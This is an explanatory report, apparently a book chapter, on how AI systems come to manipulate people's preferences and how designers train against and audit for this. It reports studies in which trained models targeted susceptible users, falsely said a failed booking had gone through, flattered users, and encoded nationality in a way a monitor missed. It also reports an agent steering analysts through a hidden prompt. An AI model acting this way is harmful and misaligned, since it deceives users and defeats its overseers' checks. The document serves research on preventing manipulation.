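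$$-100 + 100(H-1) = 100(H-2)$$

Leaving Bob alone scores higher over two steps (20 to 0), but influencing him scores higher over three (100 to 30) and over ten (800 to 100). Any system that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore turn him into a conspiracy theorist, although he doesn't want it to.

One could object that the numbers were chosen to produce this result. If Bob really hates the idea, his original values should rate the harm at well over 100, and higher still the longer he would be a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues reply that if the original Bob may raise his numbers until the system leaves him alone, the conspiracy theorist may raise his in response, and this could go on forever. The sum also assumes that a point on one Bob's scale is worth the same as a point on the other's, which philosophers dispute.

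#### Scoring by the values he started with

An obvious remedy is to score every step by the values Bob had at the start. Over ten steps, leaving him alone gains 100 points and influencing him loses 1,000, so the system leaves him alone.

But this depends on when Bob starts using the system. Suppose another website has already turned him into a conspiracy theorist. His initial values then give 100 points for every conspiracy theory, so the system keeps showing him more. If he somehow recovers his old outlook, the system will influence him to become a conspiracy theorist again, even though he now objects. Collecting his preferences again every month may not help, because if the system has kept him a conspiracy theorist, he will ask for more conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues call this *lock-in*. They also describe a therapy chatbot that learns what a user wants while he endorses unhealthy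 ways of thinking, and still encourages them after he might have begun to question them.

An assistant that relies on someone's initial values can also push them into a life they will hate. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. Once he becomes one, he hates it. An assistant that judges every outcome by his original ambition will urge him to become a poet and then keep him in that life.

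### Why none of eight objectives solves the problem

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which values count. They test them on the cases of Bob and the poet and on a few other invented cases. One of these is a news service that can serve clickbait, which briefly pleases users but then makes them distrust its recommendations.

| Objective | Values that score each step | Main weakness |
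|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's values at that step | Converts Bob if the system plans three or more steps ahead |
| Final reward | The values the person ends up with | Converts Bob even when planning a single step |
| Initial reward | The values the person started with | Locks values in; pushes the poet into poetry |
| Natural shifts reward | The values the person would have had at that step without the system | Still pushes the poet into poetry; gives up on helping people improve their values |
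| Constrained real-time reward | The person's values at that step, as long as they develop as they would have without the system | In most of the examples, allows only doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person's present values, looking one step ahead | Serves clickbait; makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | One set of values that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to choose the set, and pursuing it can still move the person away from it |
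| ParetoUD | Every set of values the person could come to have | Often allows only doing nothing |

The final reward objective fails quickly because the person judges the influence only after it has affected them. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles this objective. A rater compares answers after reading them, so the model can earn a better rating by flattering or misleading the rater.

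ParetoUD, their own proposal, is the most cautious. It accepts a policy only if the policy is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of values the person could come to hold. Among the accepted policies, it picks one for which any alternative that is better according to some of those sets of values is worse according to others. For Bob, only doing nothing qualifies.

The failures arise because the system can change what a person values. If its objective counts the values it creates, the system may gain by creating convenient ones. An objective that ignores those values can leave the person miserable after the change. Requiring all of a person's possible selves to agree avoids both problems, but it lets any one of them veto almost anything, including much teaching and therapy.

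The examples are small and their numbers are invented. They prove that each objective *can* fail, but they don't show how often it would fail with real users. A ninth objective might do better, but Carroll and colleagues doubt it because of another example. Diana is lying on the couch, tired, and an AI personal trainer can either nudge her to work out or leave her alone. She doesn't want nudges when she is tired, but once a workout has energised her, she is glad of them and thinks she should get them even when she is tired.

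Carroll and colleagues give Diana the same scores as Bob, so no formula based only on those scores can treat the two cases differently. Yet most people would object to converting Bob, while many would let the trainer nudge Diana. A critic could say that the model omits whatever makes the cases different. Carroll and colleagues largely accept this, but they doubt that designers could include everything relevant in a reward function. An assessor has to look beyond the scores at how each change comes about.

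### Is a reversible influence a better one?

Reversibility doesn't distinguish these cases either, because a single step of doing nothing undoes the effect on Bob or on Diana. Bob's case also shows that an effect can be easy to undo and still never end. The converted Bob values a pause at -100, so a system that scores by his current values won't pause. An assessor therefore has to ask who can undo the effect and whether they would have any reason to.

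Teaching is a stronger counterexample. Someone who has learned to read can't decide to see a street sign as meaningless shapes again, and few people would blame the teacher for that. The faked steering failure is over in seconds and leaves the driver's habits and values unchanged. If reversibility were the only test, it would rule out teaching people to read but allow the faked failure.

The weaving trick becomes harder to undo when a fleet repeats it. Drivers who learn that weaving cars are bluffing may not slow down for one whose steering really has failed. The operator can delete the manoeuvre overnight, but it can't make drivers believe that the next weaving car is in trouble, and that car may belong to somebody else. Checking only whether single encounters can be undone would miss this.

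A designer can use reversibility to decide how sure to be before acting. If people dislike a new way of signalling, the operator can easily withdraw it the next day. If a companion chatbot draws its users away from their friends, a software update won't restore those friendships. The chatbot therefore needs much stronger evidence before release, although neither a delayed release nor lasting damage shows by itself that anyone was manipulated.

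### Measuring whether the person can still reject the change

In her 2023 essay series *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, Nora Ammann argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. A designer who tries to avoid all influence may violate the second requirement by building a system that keeps people's values from changing. For Ammann, legitimacy depends on the process, particularly on how far people direct the change themselves, so when two people acquire the same new taste, it is possible that only one has grounds for complaint.

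Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, express a similar idea in quantities a designer could try to measure. They consider ParetoUD too conservative because doing nothing always satisfies it. They also think influence on preferences is natural and unavoidable, so they would limit how far and how fast a system moves someone's preferences compared with a baseline. Under their proposal, the system also shouldn't increase factual errors in the beliefs behind those preferences or add to conflict between short-term wants and longer-term values. The person should still endorse the course of events at the end, and when the system is unsure what they want, it should keep their options open.

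None of these measures is enough on its own. Converted Bob passes the endorsement test because it uses his final values, and by those values he endorses what happened to him. The limit on factual error would catch his case if the conspiracy theories are false, but it wouldn't catch a chatbot that makes a user care less about their friends without telling them anything untrue. The limit on the size of the shift might catch that, but only if somebody has measured what the user wanted before and chosen a sensible baseline. Kanwal and Tran leave the thresholds and the baseline open, and suggest that the right comparison for an educational system may be a human tutor rather than no teaching.

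For an assessor, the most useful thing to measure is whether the person can notice the change, revisit it and reject it. With the companion chatbot, this could work as follows:

1. *Notice.* Before people start using the chatbot, record how they want to spend their evenings and why. Three months later, ask how they think their answers have changed, before showing them the record. People misremember their old preferences anyway, so ask a group of non-users as well.
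2. *Revisit.* Have users spend a week or two without the chatbot. Then show them their earlier answers and reasons, let them hear the case for those from someone other than the chatbot, and ask which answers they now prefer.
3. *Reject.* Ask those who want to change back to try. Record how many succeed, what it costs them, and whether the chatbot does anything to keep them.

During the break in the second step, Bob would drift back to his original views. If he then didn't want the system to start again, the assessor would know that the system's constant attention had been sustaining the change. By contrast, a pupil can still do long division after a week without the tutor, but can also check the method and decide it isn't worth using. A change that survives the break may still be unacceptable, since a false belief can survive it too, so users should also hear the other side.

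The same approach works for habits. An assessor could take drivers who meet an assertive fleet every day, put them in a simulator with ordinary cars, and compare them with drivers from a city without the fleet. If the first group brakes for every car that drifts towards their lane and the second group doesn't, the fleet has changed how the first group drives in general. The assessor could then tell those drivers about the change and let them practise, to see how easily they can change back.

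People can also say in advance which changes they would welcome, which is probably the best way to distinguish Diana's case from Bob's. On a good day, Diana can ask the trainer to nudge her when she is tired, and she can switch it off, but Bob never asked for conspiracy theories. Advance requests can also make it hard for people to change their minds. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, then later tells it to ignore that and order fast food. If the assistant always obeys the first instruction, she can never change her mind, and if it always obeys the latest one, her first instruction was pointless. One compromise is to let Alice cancel the rule whenever she likes but delay the cancellation until the next day, so that she can't override the rule just because she is hungry now.

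## Training an agent to stay within the limits

A system trained to please people can learn to manipulate them without being asked to, because training rewards it for satisfying users whether it helped them or misled them. Designers can change what training rewards, but every known way of doing so fails in some cases.

### What a model learns from thumbs-up ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on ratings from simulated users. They mostly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to users played by other language models, which rated its replies. Training then made well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely, and the updated model went into the next round. The researchers did not give it a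 human model like the one a driving planner has.

| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for something harmful the user wanted to do | Encourage violence, theft or drug use |
| Booking a ticket with a faulty tool | Not mentioning the error | Claim that the booking had gone through, or talk the user out of it |
| Advice on a risky choice, such as trying smoking | The user trying it and enjoying it at first | Leave out the drawbacks |
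| Political questions | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, learned it too.

In the therapy setting, not every user would realistically reward bad advice, so the researchers also tried populations in which only a few did. A short background made each user sound either independent or gullible and dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to pick them out and encourage them, while giving everyone else sound advice. It still did so when the background didn't say outright that the user was gullible.

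Suppose 2% of users are susceptible and approve only of encouragement, while the other 98% approve only of sound advice. A model that gives everyone sound advice pleases 98% of users, and one that encourages everyone pleases 2%. A model that tells the two groups apart and gives each what it approves of pleases everyone. Training therefore favours that model, and a company watching its average approval would see only a rise from 98% to 100%.

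The researchers tried two remedies. First, they mixed standard safety data into each round of training. Even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the training data, it barely reduced the harm in the therapy setting, although it improved the model's scores on public safety tests. Second, they used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to veto harmful conversations before training. They tried several versions of the veto, including one with a constitution-style list of principles. The vetoes often helped, but no version was best across all the settings.

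In the booking task, the vetoes stopped the model from lying about the booking. It learned instead to ask whether the user really wanted to go to New York in this weather. In the therapy and political settings, the judge could recognise most of the harmful replies, but the model still learned to produce them from borderline conversations the judge did not veto.

The users in these experiments were simulated, and some of the settings were contrived. Williams and colleagues respond that their results matter as long as a small minority of real users rate replies in this way. It seems likely that such a minority exists, but the experiments can't show how large it is or how easily a model could identify its members from real conversations.

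*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) traces *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) examines how training on human ratings contributes to it. *CogManip* (2026) tested two newer models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4, by instructing them to steer users towards an option, prolong the conversation or make users more dependent. Given these goals, DeepSeek-V3.2 tended to choose emotional strategies that weaken a user's resistance. Because the experiment changed the models' instructions and not their training, it shows that a goal is enough to bring out manipulation, but not that training on user ratings would instil that goal.

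### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI ran into a version of this problem with real users. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day, which took about a day.

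The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because OpenAI changed several things at once, its account can't show how much the ratings contributed. The account also doesn't show that the model singled out vulnerable users, as models did in the simulated experiments.

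Before the release, OpenAI gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it because of the positive user data, a decision it later called wrong. The user trial was a poor check because the model had been trained partly on user approval, and a model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well in both training and the trial.

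ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Two per cent of that would be ten million people, though the 2% is a setting from an experiment, not an estimate of how many users are susceptible.

### Removing the path through the person

One remedy is to stop the agent from getting credit for what it achieves by changing people. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to specify what we want for it and easy to do damage by influencing it deliberately. A person's political beliefs are an example. Their *path-specific objective* scores an action by what it would achieve if the delicate part stayed as it would have been under some default action:

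$$\text{score}(a) = \mathbb{E}\big[U(a, Z_{\bar a})\big]$$

Here $a$ is the action under consideration, $\bar a$ the default action, $Z$ the delicate part and $U$ the agent's ordinary reward. The path test for influence incentives compares the quantity above with the agent's actual score. Path-specific training maximises that quantity, so the agent gets no credit for gains that come through $Z$.

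In a small example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and collects the 10 points. An agent with the path-specific objective values the short way as if the person were still there, which makes it worth nothing, so it goes the long way. It still takes the short way if the person falls in for some other reason, so it can respond to changes in the person's position but has no reason to cause them.

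The method removes an incentive, which helps only if the agent's side effects are harmless. Farquhar and colleagues call this condition *stability*, and their second experiment shows what happens without it. In a simulated recommender system, they treated users' preferences as delicate but allowed the system to influence users' loyalty to the service. Path-specific training slowed the drift in preferences without much loss of accuracy. But the simulated users became keener on whatever they saw, so even random recommendations changed their preferences. Similarly, a system can radicalise someone without any incentive to do so if the content that most interests them also happens to radicalise them.

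The designer also has to estimate what $Z$ would have been under the default. When effects unfold over more than one step, the designer generally can't learn this from experiments alone and needs a good simulator or further assumptions. A cruder option is to freeze $Z$ at its starting value.

In the merge example, suppose the driver's reply is delicate and the default is to wait. The driver holds speed when the car waits, so the objective scores every move as if the driver held speed. Every active move then scores below zero, as in the earlier test with an unresponsive driver, so the car waits. Faking a steering failure no longer helps the car, but neither does signaling, because a signal is useful only if somebody responds to it. Like the obstacle planner, the car gets stuck beside a busy lane. It can take a gap if the driver slows down for some other reason, just as the other agent can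 take the short way once the person is in the river, but it will never signal to get one.

Treating the driver's expectation as delicate gives the same result, because in the diagram of the merge the car can affect the driver's reply only through that expectation. A narrower fix removes only the gains that depend on the driver being wrong. The designer scores each move by how a driver who knew the car's plan and purpose would reply, which turns the disclosure test into a training objective. Only the pretence loses its advantage under this scoring, so the car cuts in. Adding a courtesy term with a weight of 1 brings the score for signalling to 3 and the score for cutting in to 2, so the car signals.

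This combination handles the merge correctly, but the car still has an incentive to change what the driver does, so it isn't a path-specific objective in Farquhar and colleagues' sense. The combination also requires a model of drivers who know what a driverless car is planning, and ordinary traffic recordings contain few of them.

### Penalising shifts that wouldn't have happened anyway

Instead of removing the path, a designer can charge the agent for using it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, did this for a recommender system that learns which items keep users engaged. Over the long run, such a system can gain by making users' tastes easier to satisfy. Their objective judges the items a user picks by three sets of preferences:

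$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \hat r_t(u_t) + \nu_1\,\hat r_t(u_0) + \nu_2\,\hat r_t(u_t^{\text{nat}})\Big]$$

Here $\hat r_t$ is how engaging the item chosen at step $t$ is, $u_t$ is what the user prefers at that point, and $u_0$ is what they preferred at the start. $u_t^{\text{nat}}$ is what they would have come to prefer "naturally", which the researchers approximate with a recommender that shows random items. The weights $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ set the penalty for moving away from the two baselines. Content that only a changed user would like scores well on the first term and badly on the others.

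The test used simulated users and gave the three terms equal weight. "Short-sighted" systems look only at the next step, while the others plan ahead.

| Recommender | Engagement by current preferences | By original preferences | By natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans ahead | 7.49 | -0.08 | -1.09 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
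| Plans ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the system that planned ahead got the most engagement, but it did so with users who were now choosing things that would not have interested them originally. The penalty largely fixed this but reduced engagement by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues call the drop slight, though a company that sells advertising would probably disagree.

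These figures assume that the designer knows exactly how users' preferences change. In practice, a model has to learn this from records of users' choices. When the researchers trained the forward-looking systems inside such a learned model, the penalty still worked. However, the learned model made the unpenalised system look better than it was, estimating its total over the three measures at 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. It ranked the systems correctly, but its estimates could badly mislead a designer deciding whether an unpenalised system was safe enough to release.

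The choice of baseline can also cause problems. If the baseline is a random selection from a catalogue full of conspiracy videos, it would shift people's views too, and that shift would count as natural under the objective. Carroll and colleagues accept that their approach will penalise some harmless systems, because nobody can list every acceptable change.

In the merge example, penalising the car for any change in the driver's behaviour works badly. Suppose the car loses $p$ seconds whenever it makes the driver do something other than hold speed. Signalling is then worth $4-p$, cutting in $6-p$ and pretending $7-p$. The car pretends if $p$ is below 7 and waits if it is above 7. No value of $p$ makes it signal, because all three moves change the driver's behaviour in the same way and so get the same penalty. The penalty has to depend on how the car gets the driver to yield, or on how much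 worse off yielding leaves them.

### Shortening the planning horizon

An agent that looks only one step ahead has no reason to change someone now for the sake of a reward later. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) distinguishes incentives present in an environment from those that training reveals to the learner. A short-sighted learning algorithm can keep an incentive hidden from the learner, even though acting on it would still increase its reward.

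But a short horizon can also make harmful influence more likely. Carroll and colleagues' paper on changing reward functions explains that shortening the horizon rules out slow kinds of influence and leaves less time to recover any reward the agent gives up to influence people. However, it also stops the agent from accounting for long-term harms that might have deterred it, such as the distrust that clickbait causes. The paper notes that YouTube explored *longer* horizons partly to avoid clickbait. Similarly, OpenAI's first explanation of the GPT-4o update, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

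In Williams and colleagues' experiments, conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, so the planning horizon could hardly have been made shorter. The model that encouraged a susceptible user did so in a single reply and was rewarded immediately.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a version for agents that still need to do long tasks. The agent maximises only the reward for its next step, but part of that reward is an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later:

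$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \big[r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)\big]$$

Here $\pi(s)$ is the action the agent takes in situation $s$, $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval. The overseer provides the foresight, so the agent has no incentive to learn a long plan whose purpose the overseer can't see.

In one test, a language model assessed invented loan applications in two steps. It rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten text alone. The researchers had built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the right answer. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to describe the same finances more gloomily for some nationalities and use that tone to decide. A monitor that checked for mentions of nationality didn't detect this. With the new method, nationality had no effect on the decisions.

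An assistant might use the same trick on a person, phrasing an early message so that the user is more likely to agree to a later one, with neither message looking wrong by itself. To prevent this, the overseer has to judge each message by how helpful it looks, without seeing whether the user eventually agreed. When Farquhar and colleagues let approval depend on what a fixed decision-making model did next, the loan model found a way to signal nationality to that model too.

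The method doesn't stop manipulation that takes only one step, and Farquhar and colleagues give sycophancy as an example. The agent also still has an incentive to influence whoever gives the approval. If the user gives it, the agent is rewarded immediately for flattery, so the overseer should be somebody else. The researchers expect some loss of performance because the agent won't learn good plans that the overseer can't understand. They didn't recommend the method for the systems of early 2025.

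Limiting the merging car's planning horizon to one merge removes its incentive to make drivers timid across a hundred meetings, but doesn't change the four scores, so the car still fakes the failure. A horizon shorter than the driver's reaction time would also remove the incentive to fake the failure, but the car's planning would then not count the benefit of signalling.

### Allowing influence only where a refusal is safe

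In the doctoral thesis *Influence-Aware Safety for Human-Robot Interaction*, Pandya (2025) holds that robots should influence people, provided the influence leads to safe outcomes. The thesis builds on work with robot arms. In *Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games*, Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy (2024) simulated a robot and a person reaching for mugs and bottles on the same table, neither knowing which object the other wanted. If the robot heads for a bottle, the person tends to switch to a mug. The robot can exploit this, but it will hit a person who doesn't switch.

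The robot treats the problem as a game against someone trying to make it fail:

$$V(x) = \max\Big\{g(x),\ \min\big\{l(x),\ \min_{u_R}\ \max_{u_H \in\, \mathcal U_H} V(x^+)\big\}\Big\}$$

The state $x$ includes the positions of both arms and the robot's beliefs about what the person will do, and $x^+$ is the next state. The function $g$ is positive when the arms collide, and $l$ is zero or less when the robot has reached an object. The robot chooses its action $u_R$ to make $V$ small, and the simulated opponent chooses $u_H$ to make it large. If $V(x)$ is zero or less, the robot can reach an object without a collision, whatever actions the opponent chooses from $\mathcal U_H$.

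The robot's caution depends on that set. If it contains every movement a person could physically make, the robot hangs back. Pandya and colleagues restrict the set to movements that a prediction model considers reasonably likely *given the robot's own plan*. The robot can then count on the person moving away when that is likely, while still guarding against the worst of the likely responses. The table gives their results over 1,000 simulated trials.

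| What the robot guards against | Collisions | Reached an object | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.5% | 71.5% | 3.5 s |
| Any possible movement | 1.4% | 97.0% | 2.6 s |
| Likely movements, ignoring its own plan | 1.5% | 98.0% | 2.5 s |
| Likely movements, given its own plan | 1.9% | 98.1% | 1.9 s |

In trials with only simulated people, using its influence made the robot 24% faster than the next-best version. It had four more collisions in 1,000 trials, a difference that could be chance. The robot performed just as well with a simulated person who never switched objects. With one who always went for whichever object the robot seemed to be going for, the collision rate doubled to 3.8%, because the prediction model's training data included no such behavior.

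"Safe" here means only that nobody gets hit. The person was reaching for a bottle and ends up with a mug, and the objective doesn't measure whether they mind. In the merge example, this kind of rule excludes the cut-in, because a driver who holds speed will crash. The car can fall back from the signal or the pretence without a collision, so the rule allows both, and the car pretends. Requiring a safe way out protects only drivers who refuse to give way, and some won't know that they can refuse.

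Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, extended the approach to language models. They trained a small model as a guardrail, to keep a situation as far as possible from failure at its closest point:

$$V(z) = \max_{\pi}\ \min_{t}\ \ell(s_t)$$

Here $z$ is the model's internal picture of the situation, $\pi$ is how it acts from then on, and $\ell(s_t)$ is the distance from failure at time $t$, such as the gap between a car and the nearest obstacle.

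In one test, the guardrail gave written advice to a simulated driver, played by another language model, whenever the driver was about to do something dangerous. The researchers told the guardrail which way the car should go, so its task was to get the driver to listen. With an ordinary driver, the share of successful trips rose from 44.9% to 64.2%. With a driver who followed only advice that seemed urgent, it rose from 26.4% to 41.6%.

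For the second driver, the guardrail learned to stress the danger and put its instructions in capitals. That's reasonable if a crash is close. But the guardrail's reward measured only the distance from obstacles, so training would favour exaggerated warnings if they worked better. A designer who uses this approach should also penalise warnings that overstate the risk, which the simulator can check because it knows where the obstacles are.

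### Training on written principles

Nobody can write a formula for every way of misleading someone in conversation, so developers also use written rules, such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec. A developer can train a model on example answers that follow the rules, then have people or other models score its new answers against those rules. OpenAI, for example, describes training first on ideal responses written by people or existing models, then applying reinforcement learning with several reward signals, including whether an answer fits the Model Spec.

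The weakness is that the rules are only one of several sources of reward. If a flattering answer gains more reward from users' ratings than it loses for breaking the rules, training will still favour flattery. OpenAI's Model Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy when the company released the sycophantic update. OpenAI concluded that stating its goals wasn't enough without strong evaluations to check whether its models met them.

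In Williams and colleagues' experiments, the judge with a constitution-style prompt didn't clearly do better than the other judges. Letting a trained model reason before it replied didn't help much either. The reasoning almost never led the model to abandon a harmful answer, and usually justified the answer by appealing to the user's well-being. A principle such as "act in the user's interest" is therefore weak protection by itself, because a model can learn to cite it in support of whatever training has rewarded.

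In both cases, though, the reward from user ratings conflicted with the written principles. The cases show that a competing reward can override such principles, but not that the principles fail when the rest of the training supports them.

Examples can make a principle harder to evade, especially if they include the tricks a model is likely to try next. A rule against lying covers a false claim that a booking went through, but not a question about the weather in New York meant to put the user off the trip. A better rule would forbid using a pretext to discourage users from their plans, and would give the weather question as an example of a violation. It would also include an example of good behavior, in which the agent admits that the booking tool failed and offers to try again. A judge can apply this rule only if it can see the failed tool call.

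The examples for the merging car could include a signal that leaves the driver time to respond, which is allowed, and a faked steering failure, which isn't. The most useful examples fall between these, such as braking for one second as if to give way and then speeding up again. The designer has to decide whether to allow such cases, because an agent that has learned only from clear ones could treat them as either allowed or forbidden.

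### Forbid, price or permit

A designer can forbid an agent to plan through people's reactions, charge it for doing so, or permit only certain kinds of influence.

| Choice | What the designer has to specify | What the merging car does | Main way of failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbid all influence | Which facts about people are off limits, and the default | Waits | Loses useful coordination, and side effects remain |
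| Price it | Whose loss counts, the baseline and the weight | Pretends if the price is low; signals or waits if it is high, depending on what the price measures | A profitable enough manipulation is still worth the price |
| Permit listed kinds | A list with measurable limits | Signals | The agent pushes each permitted move to its limit |

Forbidding influence makes most sense for people's values and political beliefs, because few services need to change them and the damage can be hard to undo. A recommender can still respond to what users like, but it loses the engagement it could gain by changing what they like. Its designers should be willing to accept that loss. Teaching and therapy are exceptions, since people use them in order to change.

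For everyday actions such as merging, a list is better, but it has to specify how the car carries out each move. If the list simply allows the car to "signal and edge over", the car will end up cutting in with its indicator on, because drivers yield more reliably when it edges over faster. The designer could require the car to signal for two seconds before it moves, to leave enough room that the other driver needn't brake hard, and to go back if that driver holds speed. A courtesy term can then discourage the car from using all the room that these limits allow. The list rules out deception and threats, so the courtesy term deals only with how much inconvenience is reasonable.

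A list of permitted moves will leave out some good ones. A car that may only wait or signal can't back up slightly at a junction to let someone else go first, even though that would be harmless. The operator can add such moves after testing them, which is slower than letting the planner discover them but gives people a chance to object.

A chatbot can produce too many different sentences to list, so its designer has to permit certain kinds of reasons, such as accurate and relevant information, and rely on a judge to recognise them. That makes it more important to weaken the incentive to manipulate. In an earlier paper on manipulation, Carroll and colleagues point out that a system that can easily influence people will often have an incentive to change them. One way to make influence harder is to take ratings from people who aren't in the conversation. Williams and colleagues note that a model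 usually knows nothing about its paid raters, so it can't tailor a trick to one of them, though it can still learn tricks that work on raters in general. The company loses some of the personalisation that made user ratings attractive, but the information about each user that makes personalisation possible also let the simulated models pick out the 2%.

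## Auditing an agent for manipulation

A carefully trained agent can still manipulate some of the people it deals with, and the company's own figures may not show it. Approval ratings can rise while an assistant misleads a few users, and merge times can fall because a car has started faking steering failures. An audit therefore has to look for the manipulation itself. It makes sense to start with documents, which are quick to read, and then move on to experiments with people, which are slow and expensive.

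### The steps in order

The auditor first reads the objective and the training signals to find out whether manipulating someone would raise the agent's score. The agent's instructions need the same attention. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) describes an experiment in which a coin flip decided which options an AI agent would recommend to data analysts. The agent got its preferences from a hidden system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users normally don't see, so an auditor who read only the training records would have missed it. An auditor can learn from documents that manipulation would raise the agent's score, but not that the agent manipulates anyone.

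Next, the auditor compares how the agent behaves with people who respond to it and with a scripted partner that nothing can influence. The comparison measures how much the agent relies on people's reactions, though good coordination relies on them too. Tests with simulated people can also mislead the auditor. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, found that the model it tested used manipulative tactics more often with simulated users than with real ones. The auditor therefore needs to check a suspicious result from a simulation with real people.

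To find out whether the influence depends on concealment, the auditor randomly divides participants into three groups. One group uses the agent without an explanation, one learns the agent's plan and purpose before using it, and one does the task without the agent. If the informed group is influenced less than the uninformed group, part of the effect depended on what people didn't know. An agent doesn't pass just because the two groups are influenced equally, since people may be unable to resist an influence they know about, as with the biased autocomplete tool. For a car, this step has to happen in a simulator, because the auditor can't brief the other drivers on a real road.

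The auditor should also ask participants what they want before they meet the agent, and later compare their answers with the outcome. Someone who wanted a cheap phone and bought an expensive one may have learned something useful or been misled, and the conversation should help show which. This comparison fails when people have no opinion to begin with. KIberblick reports that for 77% of the decisions in the experiment with analysts, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position.

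Randomising an agent's preference lets auditors measure its influence without knowing what each person would have chosen alone. Herdağdelen and colleagues did this and found that analysts were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it. Asking the analysts would have been much less reliable. None of them guessed that the agent had been assigned a preference, and 52% considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's. Turner (2026) concludes in *AI advice and expert judgment* that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence. Carroll and colleagues point out that asking people whether a system changed them can also prompt them to say yes, which could overstate its influence.

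Some effects appear only weeks or months later, so the auditor has to contact participants again. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk about research at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Gausen (2025) reports that people who used AI companions over time sought more of their company while enjoying it less. A survey after the first conversation would have recorded their enjoyment but missed the later change.

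Later opinions aren't always more accurate, though. Anthropic examined conversations that users of its Claude models had rated, and found that users rated those that could distort their beliefs, values or actions more favourably than average. Ratings fell below average when users seemed to have acted on distorted values or taken actions that weren't really their own, such as sending a message Claude had drafted. But users who had adopted false beliefs and seemed to have acted on them still rated the conversations favourably. A follow-up should therefore check what people believe as well as how satisfied they are. It should also record who stopped answering, because the people an agent has harmed most may be the hardest to reach.

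Finally, the auditor looks for groups that the agent treats differently. The auditor can, for example, make the same request many times while changing only the user's background, such as whether they live alone. This can show that the agent is more insistent with users who live alone, which no single conversation would reveal. But if the agent treats everyone alike, an auditor who tests 20 unrelated groups at the usual 5% significance level still has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. To guard against this, the auditor can search for differences in half the data and test them on the other half.

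### Judging tactics or judging effects

Some of these steps examine what the agent does, which Akbulut and colleagues call *process*, and others examine what happens to people, which they call *outcome*. They measured both in nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave their view of a public policy, an investment or a food supplement on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read cards that favoured one side. The others had at least five exchanges with Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from 2025, which had a hidden goal of arguing for one side.

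The model was also instructed to use manipulative tactics on half of the people who talked to it. For the other half, it was instructed not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. Afterwards, participants gave their view again and decided whether to act on it, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus.

To measure process, the researchers had another language model search the conversations about public policy for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt, appeals to fear and false urgency. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of replies when the model was instructed to use them, and in 8.8% when it was given only its hidden goal. However, the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's views on policy or got them to act. Both changed people's views more than the cards did.

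People were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely where it disparaged other groups. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting.

An auditor who only counts tactics will therefore estimate an agent's influence on people poorly, and may miss some of it completely. The analysts' agent, for example, used no trick that a checklist would catch, but KIberblick notes that it rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the option it didn't favour.

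Looking only at effects can be just as misleading. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same study, 55% of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws, compared with 6% of those done with it, and the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. A coin flip had settled most of the decisions, but an auditor who measured only speed and quality would have rated the agent excellent.

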